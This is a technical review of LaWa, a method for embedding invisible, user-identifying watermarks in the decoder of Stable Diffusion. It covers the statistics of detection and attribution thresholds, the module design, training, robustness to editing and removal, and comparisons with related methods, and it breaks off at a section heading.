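# LaWa: watermarking images inside the decoder of a latent diffusion model

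## Hidden messages in generated images and how a match is judged

LaWa hides an invisible message in an image while an AI image generator is making it. The company running the generator can later take an image found anywhere, read the message with a neural network, and learn whether its generator made the image and which user requested it. In *LaWa*, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, Rezaei, Akbari and colleagues described the method and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, two image generators with openly published weights. Ahmad Rezaei, of the University of British Columbia, did the work during an internship at Huawei Technologies Canada.

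Hiding a mark of this kind is called watermarking. It is an alternative to forensics, which looks for accidental traces left by the generator but makes too many mistakes to use at scale. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Stable Signature* that the best forensic detector they knew of caught half of generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in 100. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, that would be about ten million false alarms daily. A hidden message can reduce the error rate by many orders of magnitude, provided the operator sets the threshold for a match correctly.

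### From noise to pixels

LaWa applies to latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise in noisy data. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and remove noise until something new is left. Doing this directly on pixels takes a lot of computation, because a large network has to process the whole picture at every step, and there may be 25 to 1,000 steps. Rombach and colleagues moved the work to a much smaller representation of the picture, called the latent.

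The latent comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent, and its image decoder rebuilds the image from that latent. The developers train the autoencoder first, then freeze it and train the diffusion model on latents alone.

According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, each side of the latent is an eighth of the image's side, and each position holds four numbers, or channels. To generate an image of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion therefore starts with a 64 by 64 by 4 block of random noise. A denoising network repeatedly estimates the noise in the block and removes some of it, with the user's prompt guiding each estimate. The developers used fifty of these steps in their own evaluations. The finished latent has 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 colour values in the image. The image decoder turns the latent into pixels in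 a single pass, doubling the height and width three times to go from 64 to 512.

These proportions vary between models. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator whose latents are 8 by 8 with 128 channels, also for images of 512 by 512. The two-stage design has become standard for images, sound and video (*Generative modelling in latent space*, 2025).

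That essay also explains why a decoder has room to hide a message. A latent for Stable Diffusion looks like a small, noisy picture in the wrong colours. It keeps the structure of the scene but records texture only loosely, so the decoder has to supply details such as the individual blades of grass in a field. People are bad at noticing differences in these details. Two versions of the same lawn look identical side by side, and the difference shows only when someone overlays them and flips between them.

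### Marking during generation or afterwards

In post-generation watermarking, a separate program alters the finished pixels. In-generation watermarking adds the message earlier, so the pixels carry it from the start. The message can go into the starting noise, as in Tree-Ring, or into the image decoder, as in Stable Signature and LaWa. *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* also distinguishes methods that build the watermark into a model's parameters from methods that leave the model unchanged. LaWa doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its parameters let it embed a message, but the message itself is an input that the service can change for every image.

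Marking images during generation is meant to save time. Rezaei and colleagues timed six methods that mark images after generation and found that they took between 17 and 870 milliseconds per image, while LaWa added about one millisecond. The fairest comparison is with LaWa's own modules marking a finished image. This took 34 milliseconds for a 48-bit message, because the image has to go through the encoder and then twice through the decoder.

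In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) also argue that a mark added after generation is more vulnerable to cropping, rotation and other manipulation because it is not part of the synthesis. LaWa's own figures give little support to this as a general rule, since the extractor (the network that reads the message) did almost equally well whether the modules marked the image during generation or afterwards.

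Google considered the same trade-off and chose post-generation marking. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's system for marking images, explains that the system has to cover everything Google's present and future models produce, while an in-generation method is tied to one architecture and version. Post-generation marking requires extra computation, which matters most for still images because marking cannot begin until generation has finished. Cao and colleagues list SynthID as an in-generation method, but Google describes the image system as post-generation. Rebuffi and colleagues, at Meta, call marking finished pixels the industry's method of choice, though their own latent-space marking ran up to 20 times faster.

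### Who holds the model

Rezaei and colleagues assume that users reach the generator only through a service, sending prompts and getting images back without access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. This assumption matters because LaWa's modules are extra layers in the decoder, and the authors concede that a hostile user with the weights might be able to remove them and generate unmarked images. Marking images after generation is even weaker for an open model, since the marking step is separate code that a user can leave out. LaWa is therefore useful to a company that sells access to a generator, but of little use to one that publishes its weights.

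Such a service assigns each user a message, stores it in a database and writes it into every image that user generates. In LaWa's main tests the message is a string of 48 bits, which allows about 281 trillion different messages, more than enough for every user. But cropping, compressing or recolouring an image can make the extractor get some bits wrong, which makes it harder to tell the messages apart.

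### Detection and attribution

The service may want to know whether its generator made a given image (detection) or which of its users made it (attribution). In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) define attribution as a step after detection, in which the service credits an image detected as its own to the user whose message is closest to the one extracted from the image.

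In both tasks, the service compares the extracted bits with a stored message and counts the positions where they agree. The bit accuracy is this count divided by the length of the message. For example, 41 agreeing bits out of 48 give a bit accuracy of about 0.85, while random guessing gives about 0.5. The service declares a match if the count reaches a required number.

Setting the required number means asking how often an unmarked image would reach it by luck. Rezaei and colleagues, following Fernandez and colleagues, assume that the bits the extractor reads from an unmarked image behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. For a message of k bits and a requirement of at least t agreeing bits, the false positive rate for detection is then the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

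FPR_det = [C(k, t) + C(k, t+1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of k. Attribution among N users means making N such comparisons, each with its own chance of a lucky match. All N fail with probability (1 − FPR_det)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

FPR_att = 1 − (1 − FPR_det)^N

which is close to N times FPR_det as long as the result is small. The same calculation covers a marked image credited to the wrong person, because a stranger's randomly drawn message agrees with the extracted bits no more often than chance would have it.

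The table below shows what the formulas give for 48 bits. The last column is the number of users a service can have before its false positive rate for attribution exceeds one in a million.

| Agreeing bits required | Chance that an unmarked image matches one given message | Most users at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 3.1 in 100,000 | none |
| 41 | 3.1 in 10 million | 3 |
| 44 | 7.6 in 10 billion | about 1,300 |
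| 45 | 6.6 in 100 billion | about 15,000 |
| 46 | 4.2 in a trillion | about 239,000 |
| 47 | 1.7 in 10 trillion | about 5.7 million |
| 48 | 3.6 in a quadrillion | about 281 million |

A service with 100,000 users therefore needs 46 agreeing bits, and one with a million users needs 47, which allows only one wrong bit. A threshold of 41 is strict enough for a single message, but with a million users, about 27% of unmarked images would match somebody. N is the number of users the service compares against, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the service can shrink this list by leaving out verified users or by using other evidence such as IP addresses. A longer message also allows more wrong bits, but it somewhat reduces image quality and how well the bits survive editing.

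The LaWa paper uses its matching threshold, n, inconsistently. Its rule is that a match needs more than n agreeing bits. Its n of 45 for 100,000 users fits that rule, since 46 bits are required. For a million users it gives n as 47, which under the same rule would require all 48 bits to agree. The calculation requires only 47, so there n must mean "at least". Fernandez and colleagues have the same inconsistency between their rule and their formula. Their thresholds of 41 bits for one user and 44 for a thousand agree with the table if read as "at least".

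### Detected but not attributed

Because attribution needs more matching bits than detection, an edited image can still be detected after it can no longer be attributed. If the extractor reads each bit correctly 95% of the time after an edit, and errors are independent, the image will reach the 41 matching bits needed for detection in 99.8% of cases, but the 47 needed to identify one user among a million in only about 30%.

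The 41-bit threshold applies to a service that puts one shared message in all its images. Rezaei and colleagues tested detection with a single message and tested attribution separately with 50,000 different ones. If each user has a personal message instead, detection also has to search the whole list. Jiang and colleagues count an image as the service's own when it matches at least one user's message, so detection and attribution need the same number of matching bits at equal false positive rates. The service can still accept a higher false positive rate for detection, which is the weaker claim. With a million users, it might call an image its own at 45 matching bits, wrongly flagging about one unmarked image in 15,000, and name a user only at 47.

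### When the coin is not fair

All these probabilities depend on the coin-toss assumption, which a trained extractor does not necessarily satisfy. Fernandez and colleagues found that theirs did not, because its output bits on unmarked images were correlated and strongly biased towards certain values. They corrected the extractor's output to remove the bias and the correlations, and they state that the formulas hold only if the assumption does.

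For any string the extractor produces, the number of bits that agree with a randomly drawn message follows a binomial distribution. Drawing messages at random helps only on average, though, because a service draws one message and uses it on millions of images. If the extractor tends to return similar strings for ordinary photographs, some messages will match far too many of them and others hardly any. Jiang and colleagues allow for a bias by letting the chance of agreement at each bit rise above one half. Raising it to 55% makes 41 or more agreements out of 48 about 25 times more likely, from 3.1 in 10 million to about 77 in 10 million. Rezaei and colleagues accept that the bits from LaWa's extractor may not be independent, so they also counted false matches directly on a million ordinary photographs.

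## How LaWa writes a message in the decoder and reads it back

LaWa adds four small networks, called embedding modules, to Stable Diffusion's image decoder. The decoder works in stages and passes the image between them as a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that grow toward the full image size. Each module turns the 48-bit message into a small adjustment and adds it to the feature maps at one stage. The decoder otherwise runs as usual, and the image it outputs carries the message.

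### Inside one module

A module has two trainable parts, a linear layer and a convolution, with a copying step between them. It works in this order:

1. The linear layer multiplies the message by a matrix of learned weights. The result is a block 8 positions high and 8 wide, with as many channels as the feature maps have at that stage.
2. The module repeats the block like a floor tile until the copies cover the whole feature map.
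3. The convolution, which computes each output number from a small neighbourhood of inputs, turns the tiled pattern into a residual of the same size as the feature maps.
4. The module adds the residual to the feature maps and passes the sum on.

As a formula, with z for the feature maps and m for the message:

z_marked = z + Conv(Tile(Linear(m)))

For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent is 64 by 64, so the first module lays down 64 copies of its 8 by 8 block. The block stays the same size while the feature maps double in height and width, so later modules lay down more copies, each covering a smaller patch of the image. The fourth module's position is less clear, because this decoder doubles the size only three times. *WMAdapter* (Ci, Song and colleagues, 2024), which describes a similar method, counts four upsampling blocks in the same decoder, so LaWa's fourth module probably sits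 before the last of them, which works at full size.

Rezaei and colleagues set the convolution's weights to zero before training, a technique from earlier work on adding controls to already trained image generators. A convolution with zero weights outputs zeros for any input, so the modified decoder starts out producing exactly the same image as the original. Random starting weights would add noise to the features, which training would then have to remove. The weights can still learn from zero, because the size of each weight's first update depends on the convolution's input, which is not zero.

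The decoder's original layers stay frozen while the modules train, so training does not reduce those layers' ability to render images. The marked image can still degrade because the frozen layers receive altered features, and only the training objective keeps the alteration small.

In the paper's notation, each module takes both the feature maps and the message as input. But in the steps the paper describes, the feature maps only determine how far to tile the block. If that is their only role, a given message always produces the same residual, and any adjustment to the picture happens in the later frozen layers. Those layers evidently make some adjustment, since LaWa's marked images change more in busy textures than in plain areas.

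Later methods give the module access to the picture. *GenPTW* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches within its own system using PSNR, which measures in decibels how close two images are pixel by pixel (higher is closer). Adding the message directly gave 30.1 dB, while a module that adapted it to the picture gave 35.5 dB, with the same share of bits read correctly. A cruder way of combining message and picture reached only 18 dB, so access to the picture does not guarantee an improvement. Rebuffi and colleagues found that average bit accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.8% when their latent watermarker had no access to the picture. LaWa probably loses some image quality or robustness by using simpler modules.

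### Training the modules and the extractor together

Training uses latents that the frozen encoder produces from ordinary photographs, so it requires no prompts or diffusion. The modules later work on latents from the diffusion process because both kinds belong to the same latent space.

At each training step, the encoder compresses a photograph into a latent. The original decoder turns the latent into an unmarked image, and the modified decoder turns it into a marked one. The training program then either leaves the marked image unchanged or applies a randomly chosen edit. The edit may be a crop that keeps 8% to 95% of the area, a rotation of 2 to 46 degrees, resizing, blur, noise, JPEG compression, or a change of brightness or contrast. The extractor predicts each bit of the message from the resulting image. It is a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image-recognition network, with a new final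 layer that has one output per bit.

During training, images are edited only once the extractor reads 75% of bits correctly. The modules then learn to write a message that survives editing, but only the kinds of edits used in training. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that LaWa may do poorly on other kinds.

Training adjusts the modules and the extractor to reduce one total loss:

L = 0.1 · L_pixel + 1.0 · L_LPIPS + 1.0 · L_critic + 2.0 · L_bits

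L_pixel is the squared difference between the marked and unmarked images. L_LPIPS is a learned measure of how different the two look to a person, where lower means closer. L_critic comes from an extra network, the critic, that learns to give unmarked images high scores and marked images low ones. The modules learn to raise the critic's score for marked images, which trains them to remove the differences the critic uses to detect the mark. L_bits is the cross-entropy between the true message and the extractor's predictions, which penalises confident wrong predictions most.

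The first three terms compare the marked image with the decoder's unmarked output instead of the original photograph. *ALIEN* (2026), which describes another latent watermark, explains that the autoencoder permanently loses some detail, so a comparison with the photograph would also train the watermark to repair that loss.

LaWa's training set was 100,000 photographs from the MIRFlickR collection, cropped to 256 by 256 pixels. Forty passes through them took two days on eight GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Ci and colleagues trained their modules in about five hours, also on eight GPUs, by using a frozen, ready-made extractor. Learning to write and read at the same time takes longer, but a service has to do it only once per autoencoder, because the trained modules work with any diffusion model that uses the same autoencoder. Rezaei and colleagues trained LaWa for six autoencoders and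 found that image quality and accuracy both fell slightly as the autoencoder compressed more heavily.

### Block size and repetition

Tiling the block puts many copies of the message in the image, so that a crop leaves some behind. The size of the block turns out to matter a great deal:

| Block size | PSNR (dB) | Bit accuracy, unedited | After a crop to the central 10% | After a 15-degree rotation |
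|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 30.9 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 4 by 4 | 32.4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 8 by 8 | 33.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 16 by 16 | 34.4 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 32 by 32 | 34.5 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Larger blocks improve the image but make the message unreadable after cropping or rotation. This may be because the extractor often has to learn from fragments of a larger block, though this is an inference that the paper does not test. The training images are 256 by 256, so their latents are 32 by 32 and fit 16 copies of an 8 by 8 block, four copies of a 16 by 16 block, or a single 32 by 32 block. A crop to 10% of the area leaves about 10 by 10 latent positions, which is enough for one whole 8 by 8 pattern but only about 40% of a 16 by 16 one.

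The count applies only to the first module, since the later ones fit in more copies. It also doesn't explain an accuracy of 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The test used ten 48-bit messages, so chance would rarely move the average more than about 0.05 from 0.5. Either the extractor consistently read some bits backwards or the figure is a misprint.

Very small blocks also do badly, even though they repeat most often. A 2 by 2 block may have too few numbers to encode the 48 bits, since it has only a sixteenth as many as an 8 by 8 block.

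Using several modules helps less than choosing the right block. With one module, LaWa reached 30.8 dB and an accuracy of 0.90 after the 10% crop. Adding a second module brought most of the gain in accuracy, raising the figures to 32.8 dB and 0.94, and using all four gave 33.5 dB and 0.95.

### Image quality against accuracy

A PSNR of 33.5 dB means that colour values are typically off by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Several older watermarks stay closer to the original. Rezaei and colleagues argue that visible flaws matter more than pixel error, because nobody has an unmarked original to compare with when LaWa adds the message during generation. This argument is fair for a picture generated from a prompt, but weaker for a finished photograph, whose owner has the original.

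The weight on L_bits controls how much quality LaWa gives up for accuracy. The table shows six weights, from lowest to highest, with accuracy measured after cropping each image to the central 40%, then doubling its brightness, then applying JPEG compression at quality 80.

| Setting | PSNR (dB) | Bit accuracy after combined edits |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest weight | 34.8 | 0.65 |
| | 33.8 | 0.75 |
| LaWa's choice, 2.0 | 33.5 | 0.94 |
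| | 33.1 | 0.96 |
| | 30.6 | 0.97 |
| Highest weight | 28.5 | 0.99 |

The weight LaWa uses looks right. Raising the weight to that value from the one in the row above loses 0.3 dB and gains 19 percentage points, whereas raising it further to the highest value loses 5 dB and gains only five points.

Without the critic loss, PSNR fell to 29.5 dB and visible artefacts appeared. Without the LPIPS loss, accuracy after the combined edits rose to 0.99, but the images again had visible artefacts. The pixel loss has the smallest weight, yet removing it cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.73. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 1.0 also cut accuracy, to 0.84, and improved PSNR by only 0.4 dB.

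### Longer messages

Rezaei and colleagues also trained LaWa with messages of 32 to 128 bits. The last column of this table applies the matching formulas to a service that has a million users and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of attributing an unmarked image to a user.

| Message length | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy after 10% crop | After 15-degree rotation | After combined edits | Bits that must agree |
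|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 34.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | more than 32 |
| 48 | 33.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 47 |
| 64 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 59 |
| 96 | 32.8 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 82 |
| 128 | 31.9 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 103 |

A 32-bit message cannot meet this standard even when every bit is right, although short messages have the best bit accuracy. A 48-bit message can meet it with at most one wrong bit, and a 64-bit message with at most five. If errors were independent and every image had the average accuracy, a 48-bit message would meet the standard in about 21% of images after the combined edits, and a 64-bit message in about 90%. The shares would be 30% and 71% after the 10% crop, and 42% and 59% after the rotation. Real errors cluster in some images, so these percentages are useful for comparing lengths but do not predict how many images a service could trace.

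For a service this large, 64 bits looks like a better choice than 48, although it lowers image quality by 0.4 dB. The 96-bit version would pass only about 3% of the time after the rotation. The 128-bit version would pass at least 88% of the time after any of the three edits, but its LPIPS score is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the 48-bit version, and the extractor misreads 5% of its bits even in unedited images.

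### Whether a shared latent helps

Rezaei and colleagues give a general reason for putting the watermark in the decoder. Many watermarking methods convert an image into an internal representation, alter that, and convert it back. A latent diffusion model already has such a representation, its latent. The researchers call it suboptimal to use separate latents for generation and watermarking, and say that sharing one improves the balance between quality and robustness.

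LaWa can also mark finished images. It decodes the image's latent twice, once with the modules and once without, and adds the difference to the original image. This adds the watermark without the blurring and other losses that passing the image through the autoencoder would cause.

With 48-bit messages on the same generated images, marking after generation and marking during generation both gave an average bit accuracy of 0.97. PSNR was 33.45 dB for marking after generation and 33.52 dB for marking during it. Each method did slightly better on some individual edits. The only measured benefit of marking during generation is therefore the time it saves.

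Gan and colleagues also tested LaWa both ways, with less even results. Marking images during generation gave 35.1 dB, compared with 32.9 dB for marking finished images, and accuracy was equal or higher after every edit they tried. However, they used generated images for one test and ordinary photographs for the other, so the difference may come from the images. In LaWa's own test on photographs from the CLIC collection, marking finished images gave 35.6 dB and an average accuracy of 0.98, slightly better than its results on generated images.

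Neither comparison shows whether the shared latent itself is an advantage, because LaWa uses the same autoencoder in both modes. LaWa's lead over older methods doesn't show this either, since those methods also differ in their networks and training. A proper test would train one watermarker to work on latents and another to work on pixels, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

Rebuffi and colleagues did this in January 2026 with DistSeal, their latent watermarker. They gave the two versions the same extractor design, training edits and schedule, and 64-bit messages. They changed the embedding network only as far as the smaller latent required, and they set the strength of the mark separately for each version. On 50,000 images from a diffusion model, the results were:

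| | Latent version | Pixel version |
|---|---|---|
| Average bit accuracy | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| Bit accuracy after combined edits | 84.3% | 97.3% |
| PSNR | 31.1 dB | 43.5 dB |
| Marking time per image on a CPU | 3 ms | 63 ms |

Rebuffi and colleagues call the latent version's robustness "competitive", which is reasonable for the average but generous for the combined edits. After those edits, the latent version gets about ten of its 64 bits wrong, compared with fewer than two for the pixel version. A service with a million users could tolerate only five errors. The latent version also changed the pixels more, so a fainter watermark does not explain its lower robustness. Results were similar on a second generator, which predicts images piece by piece. After combined edits, the latent version scored 82.4% and the pixel version 93.9%.

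This counts against the idea that watermarks generally work better in the generator's latent space, but DistSeal alters the latent once, before decoding starts, while LaWa adds its message at several stages inside the decoder. In a further DistSeal experiment, closer to LaWa's design, Rebuffi and colleagues retrained the decoder itself to reproduce the watermarks, with one fixed message. When the decoder learned only by copying marked images, it reproduced the latent watermark with 94.4% average accuracy but the pixel watermark with only 51.4%, barely better than guessing. With some guidance from the extractor, the decoder trained on the latent watermark reached 96.8% on average and 91.3% after combined edits, better than the watermarker it had learned from. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that a decoder has difficulty producing the fine pixel patterns of an ordinary watermark but can more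 easily produce patterns that start in the latent. That gives some support to LaWa's approach of training its modules through the decoder, though the pixel watermarker applied directly to finished images was still more robust.

Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against latent watermarks in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*. Their main theorems concern methods that recover the mark by running the diffusion process backwards, which can magnify small changes to the pixels. LaWa's extractor instead reads the message directly from the pixels, so these theorems do not cover it.

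## How LaWa held up against editing and removal in its authors' tests

In 2024, Rezaei and colleagues reported that a 48-bit LaWa message survives most ordinary editing nearly intact, though small crops and very strong compression cause errors. Their main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,000 prompts, half of them captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and half from MagicPrompt, a collection of Stable Diffusion prompts. They generated an image from each prompt with each of 10 messages, which gave 10,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels. They then edited the images and measured how many bits the extractor still read correctly.

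### Ordinary edits

This table combines the main test with some stronger edits from the paper's supplement. The last column shows the range of each edit during training.

| Edit | Bit accuracy | Range in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | included |
| Centre crop to 10% of the area | 0.95 | 8% to 95% |
| Random crop to 10% of the area | 0.91 or 0.85 | 8% to 95% |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 0.96 | 2 to 46 degrees |
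| Rotation by 25 degrees | 0.89 | 2 to 46 degrees |
| Blur, kernel size 7 | 0.99 | 3 to 19 |
| Blur, kernel size 19 | 0.93 | 3 to 19 |
| Contrast doubled | 1.00 | 0 to 3 times |
| Brightness doubled | 1.00 | 0 to 3 times |
| JPEG at quality 70 | 1.00 | 40 to 100 |
| JPEG at quality 30 | 0.98 | 40 to 100 |
| JPEG at quality 10 | 0.82 | 40 to 100 |
| Combined: centre crop to 40%, brightness doubled, JPEG at quality 80 | 0.94 | each part separately |

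Most of these edits fall within the training ranges, so the table mainly shows how LaWa handles damage it was trained on. JPEG compression below quality 40 falls outside those ranges. The extractor still worked well at quality 30, but at quality 10 it misread about nine of the 48 bits. Shortening the message didn't help at quality 10, where the 32-bit version scored only 0.72.

The combined edit is also partly new, because training applied only one edit at a time. An accuracy of 0.94 means about three wrong bits, so LaWa's training on single edits carries over fairly well to a sequence of them. The paper has no results for entirely different edits, such as mirroring an image, covering part of it with text, or photographing it on a screen.

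Random crops are a weak point, and the paper's figures for them are inconsistent. For a random crop to 10%, the main table gives a bit accuracy of 0.91, while two tables in the supplement give 0.85. The discussion of the main table gives 90%, which is the table's figure for marking finished images. One table in the supplement gives 0.90 for a random crop to 40%, but another gives 0.96 for a harsher crop to 30%. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.91 would mean that about 94% of images reach the 41 matching bits needed to detect a single shared message, compared with only about 57% at 0.85.

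The paper doesn't explain why random crops do more damage than centre crops of the same size. One likely reason is that a centre crop always cuts the repeating pattern in the same place, whereas a random crop can start anywhere in it.

Some older watermarks did better than LaWa on the edits where LaWa scored lowest. FNNS, which adjusts each finished image over several rounds, scored 0.96 after the random crop. RoSteALS, which hides its message in an autoencoder's latent, scored 0.97 after JPEG at quality 10. But FNNS fell to 0.54 after moderate blur and RoSteALS to 0.51 after the centre crop, both close to guessing, while no edit in the test reduced LaWa's score that far.

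The results also hold for existing photographs that LaWa marks. On 900 photographs from the DIV2K collection, average accuracy was 0.98, the same as on the CLIC photographs. Accuracy after the centre crop was 1.00 on both sets, compared with 0.95 for generated images. This may be because the photographs were larger, with a longer side of 1,024 pixels, so a crop to 10% kept more pixels. After the combined edit, accuracy was slightly lower than for generated images, at 0.90 on CLIC and 0.91 on DIV2K.

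### Images edited by the generator itself

Stable Diffusion can also work from a picture that a user uploads, and the paper calls one such function "image editing". The generator produces a new version of the picture, and LaWa marks that version as the image decoder turns it into pixels. This is different from editing an image that has already been marked.

Rezaei and colleagues tested three such functions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 1,000 images for each and a different message in every image:

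- **Image editing** changes an existing picture to fit a new text description.
- **Inpainting** fills in a hidden part of a picture, in this test between 1% and 50% of it.
- **Super-resolution** enlarges a picture, here from 128 by 128 pixels to 512 by 512.

| Task | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy after centre crop to 10% | After 15-degree rotation | After combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image (version 1.4) | 33.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
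| Image editing (version 2.1) | 34.2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Inpainting (version 2.1) | 33.7 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Super-resolution (version 2.1) | 35.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

LaWa works about equally well for all four tasks. This makes sense because each task ends with the decoder turning a latent into pixels, and LaWa's modules act only at that stage. Random crops to 10% again caused more errors, with accuracies between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three functions.

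A service can therefore mark altered photographs as well as pictures generated from a prompt. But the paper does not test whether the mark survives when someone alters a LaWa image with another company's AI editor. It also does not test what happens when one user uploads an image that already carries another user's message. The decoder would then write a second message, and the service would need to know which of the two the extractor returns.

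### Rebuilding the image with another network

Regeneration is more likely than ordinary editing to remove a watermark because a network rebuilds the whole image and may leave out faint patterns. Rezaei and colleagues tested LaWa against two learned image compressors and two families of autoencoders, each at several strengths.

The message largely survived the gentlest regeneration settings. Stronger settings lowered both bit accuracy and image quality. The authors conclude that any setting strong enough to remove the watermark also severely damages the image, with a PSNR below 24 dB. A PSNR of 24 dB corresponds to a typical colour error of about 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They measured PSNR against the watermarked image, so it reflects only the damage from regeneration.

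One of the autoencoders was the one LaWa itself uses, which an attacker could easily obtain because Stable Diffusion's weights are public. Bit accuracy was still about 85% after images passed through it, and the authors say the attack does not erase the watermark.

At 85% bit accuracy, about seven of the 48 bits are wrong. If errors were independent, about 57% of images would still have the 41 matching bits needed to detect one shared message, but only about 0.4% would have the 47 needed to identify one user among a million. The authors' argument that removal ruins the image therefore applies to erasing the message completely. Two wrong bits are enough to prevent attribution, and much milder regeneration may cause them.

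The test also left out regeneration by a diffusion model, so LaWa's 2024 results do not show how well the watermark would survive it. The compressors and autoencoders in the test lose more detail at stronger settings, which is why removing the watermark visibly damaged the image. A diffusion model can replace lost detail with plausible new detail, so the image may still look good after the watermark is gone.

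### From bit accuracy to decisions

To test detection, Rezaei and colleagues generated 1,000 images with the same message. The service could detect 99% of them at a false positive rate of about one in 10^15 when they were unedited, made twice as bright, or compressed at JPEG quality 60. Even requiring all 48 bits to match only comes close to that rate, so the extractor must have recovered every bit from almost all of these images.

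The attribution test used 50,000 messages, with two images generated for each. It simulated a service with a million users by assuming that the other 950,000 had not made any images. With the chance of a false attribution set at one in a million, the service could name the right user for 99% of images that were unedited, brightened, or compressed at JPEG quality 70.

Heavier edits affected the two tasks very differently. The table compares the measured results with those expected from the average bit accuracy if errors were independent. The detection figures are for a false positive rate of one in a billion.

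| Edit | Detected, 44 bits required | Predicted | Attributed among a million users, 47 bits required | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop to 10% | over 95% | 91% | under 60% | 30% |
| Combined edit | 83% | 84% | under 70% | 21% |

Detection succeeds more often than attribution because it tolerates three more wrong bits. An image with two, three or four wrong bits passes the detection threshold but fails the attribution threshold. After the crop, more than a third of the images fall in this range.

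Attribution also worked much better than the average accuracy would suggest, if the true figures are close to the limits the paper gives. Errors would then be concentrated in some images, while many others have at most one wrong bit. The combined edit seems to concentrate errors more than the crop does, leaving more images with a watermark too damaged to detect but also more that can still be attributed. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different images and messages.

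The paper doesn't specify the type of crop used in these tests, but it was probably a centre crop. Random crops with an average accuracy of 0.85 leave an average of about seven wrong bits per image, which wouldn't be possible if over 95% of images had four or fewer. Detection and attribution could therefore be considerably worse after random crops than the table suggests.

In the test with a million users, no image was attributed to the wrong user. Every failure left an image unattributed, which is the safer error for a service that might act against a user. But the test was too small to confirm a false positive rate of one in a million. The coin-toss formula predicts about 0.02 false attributions among 100,000 images, so finding none was almost certain if the formula was right, and likely even if the true rate was several times higher.

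### The check on a million photographs

The false positive rates above depend on the coin-toss assumption. To check it, Rezaei and colleagues ran the extractor on a million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image-recognition networks. They compared each result with 100 random messages and averaged the false positive rate across them. For thresholds above 33 bits, the measured rate was lower than the formula predicted.

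The paper misstates LaWa's false-positive rate at a threshold of 41. It says that LaWa wrongly flags one photograph in 10 million, which is 10^-7, the same rate it gives for the formula. But it writes the rate as 10^-10, which is one in 10 billion. The experiment could not have measured a rate that low. It compared a million photographs with 100 messages, so a single match among those 100 million comparisons would be a rate of 10^-8. The formula predicts about 31 matches, and the paper does not say how many there were.

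More seriously, averaging over random messages hides the bias that the check should reveal. Even if an extractor returned the same 48 bits for every photograph, its false positive rate averaged over all possible messages would equal the rate given by the formula.

The authors describe the low measured rate as a good result, but it may be a warning sign. If the 100 messages they drew matched less often than the formula predicts, other messages must match more often. If the extractor's outputs were evenly spread, the measured rate would have followed the formula closely, except at the highest thresholds, where matches are rare. A consistent shortfall suggests that the extractor returns similar strings for many photographs. A user whose message is close to those strings could be blamed for far more images than the formula predicts.

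A service can guard against this by testing the messages it plans to use. It needs to run the extractor only once on a large set of unmarked images, and comparing the results with every user's message then takes little computation. It can replace any message that matches too often. The set should include edited images and images from other generators, since the ImageNet check covered only photographs resized to 512 by 512 pixels.

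### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Rezaei and colleagues state, among other limits, that LaWa's modules can be removed and that its robustness depends on training with similar edits. The drop at JPEG quality 10 fits the second limit, though compression at that level removes so much of the image's detail that training on it might not have helped much.

The LaWa paper warns that invisible watermarks in general have limited robustness to newer learned removal methods, and that a hostile user could use rapidly improving image-modification models to evade LaWa.

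A challenge at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed how serious a problem removal is for watermarks in general. Entrants tried to remove watermarks without spoiling the images, and knew which method had produced the watermark in only one of the two tracks. In *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (2025), the organisers reported that 298 teams took part and that the top five in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, reported a removal rate of 95.7% with negligible loss of quality. LaWa was not among the watermarks named in the challenge, so these rates are not estimates of how often such methods would defeat it.

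## LaWa compared with Stable Signature and Tree-Ring

LaWa, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring all mark an image while a diffusion model generates it. LaWa adds modules to the image decoder, Stable Signature retrains the decoder, and Tree-Ring changes the random noise that generation starts from. These differences largely determine how many users a service can tell apart and what happens to the mark once the model's weights are public.

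### Stable Signature

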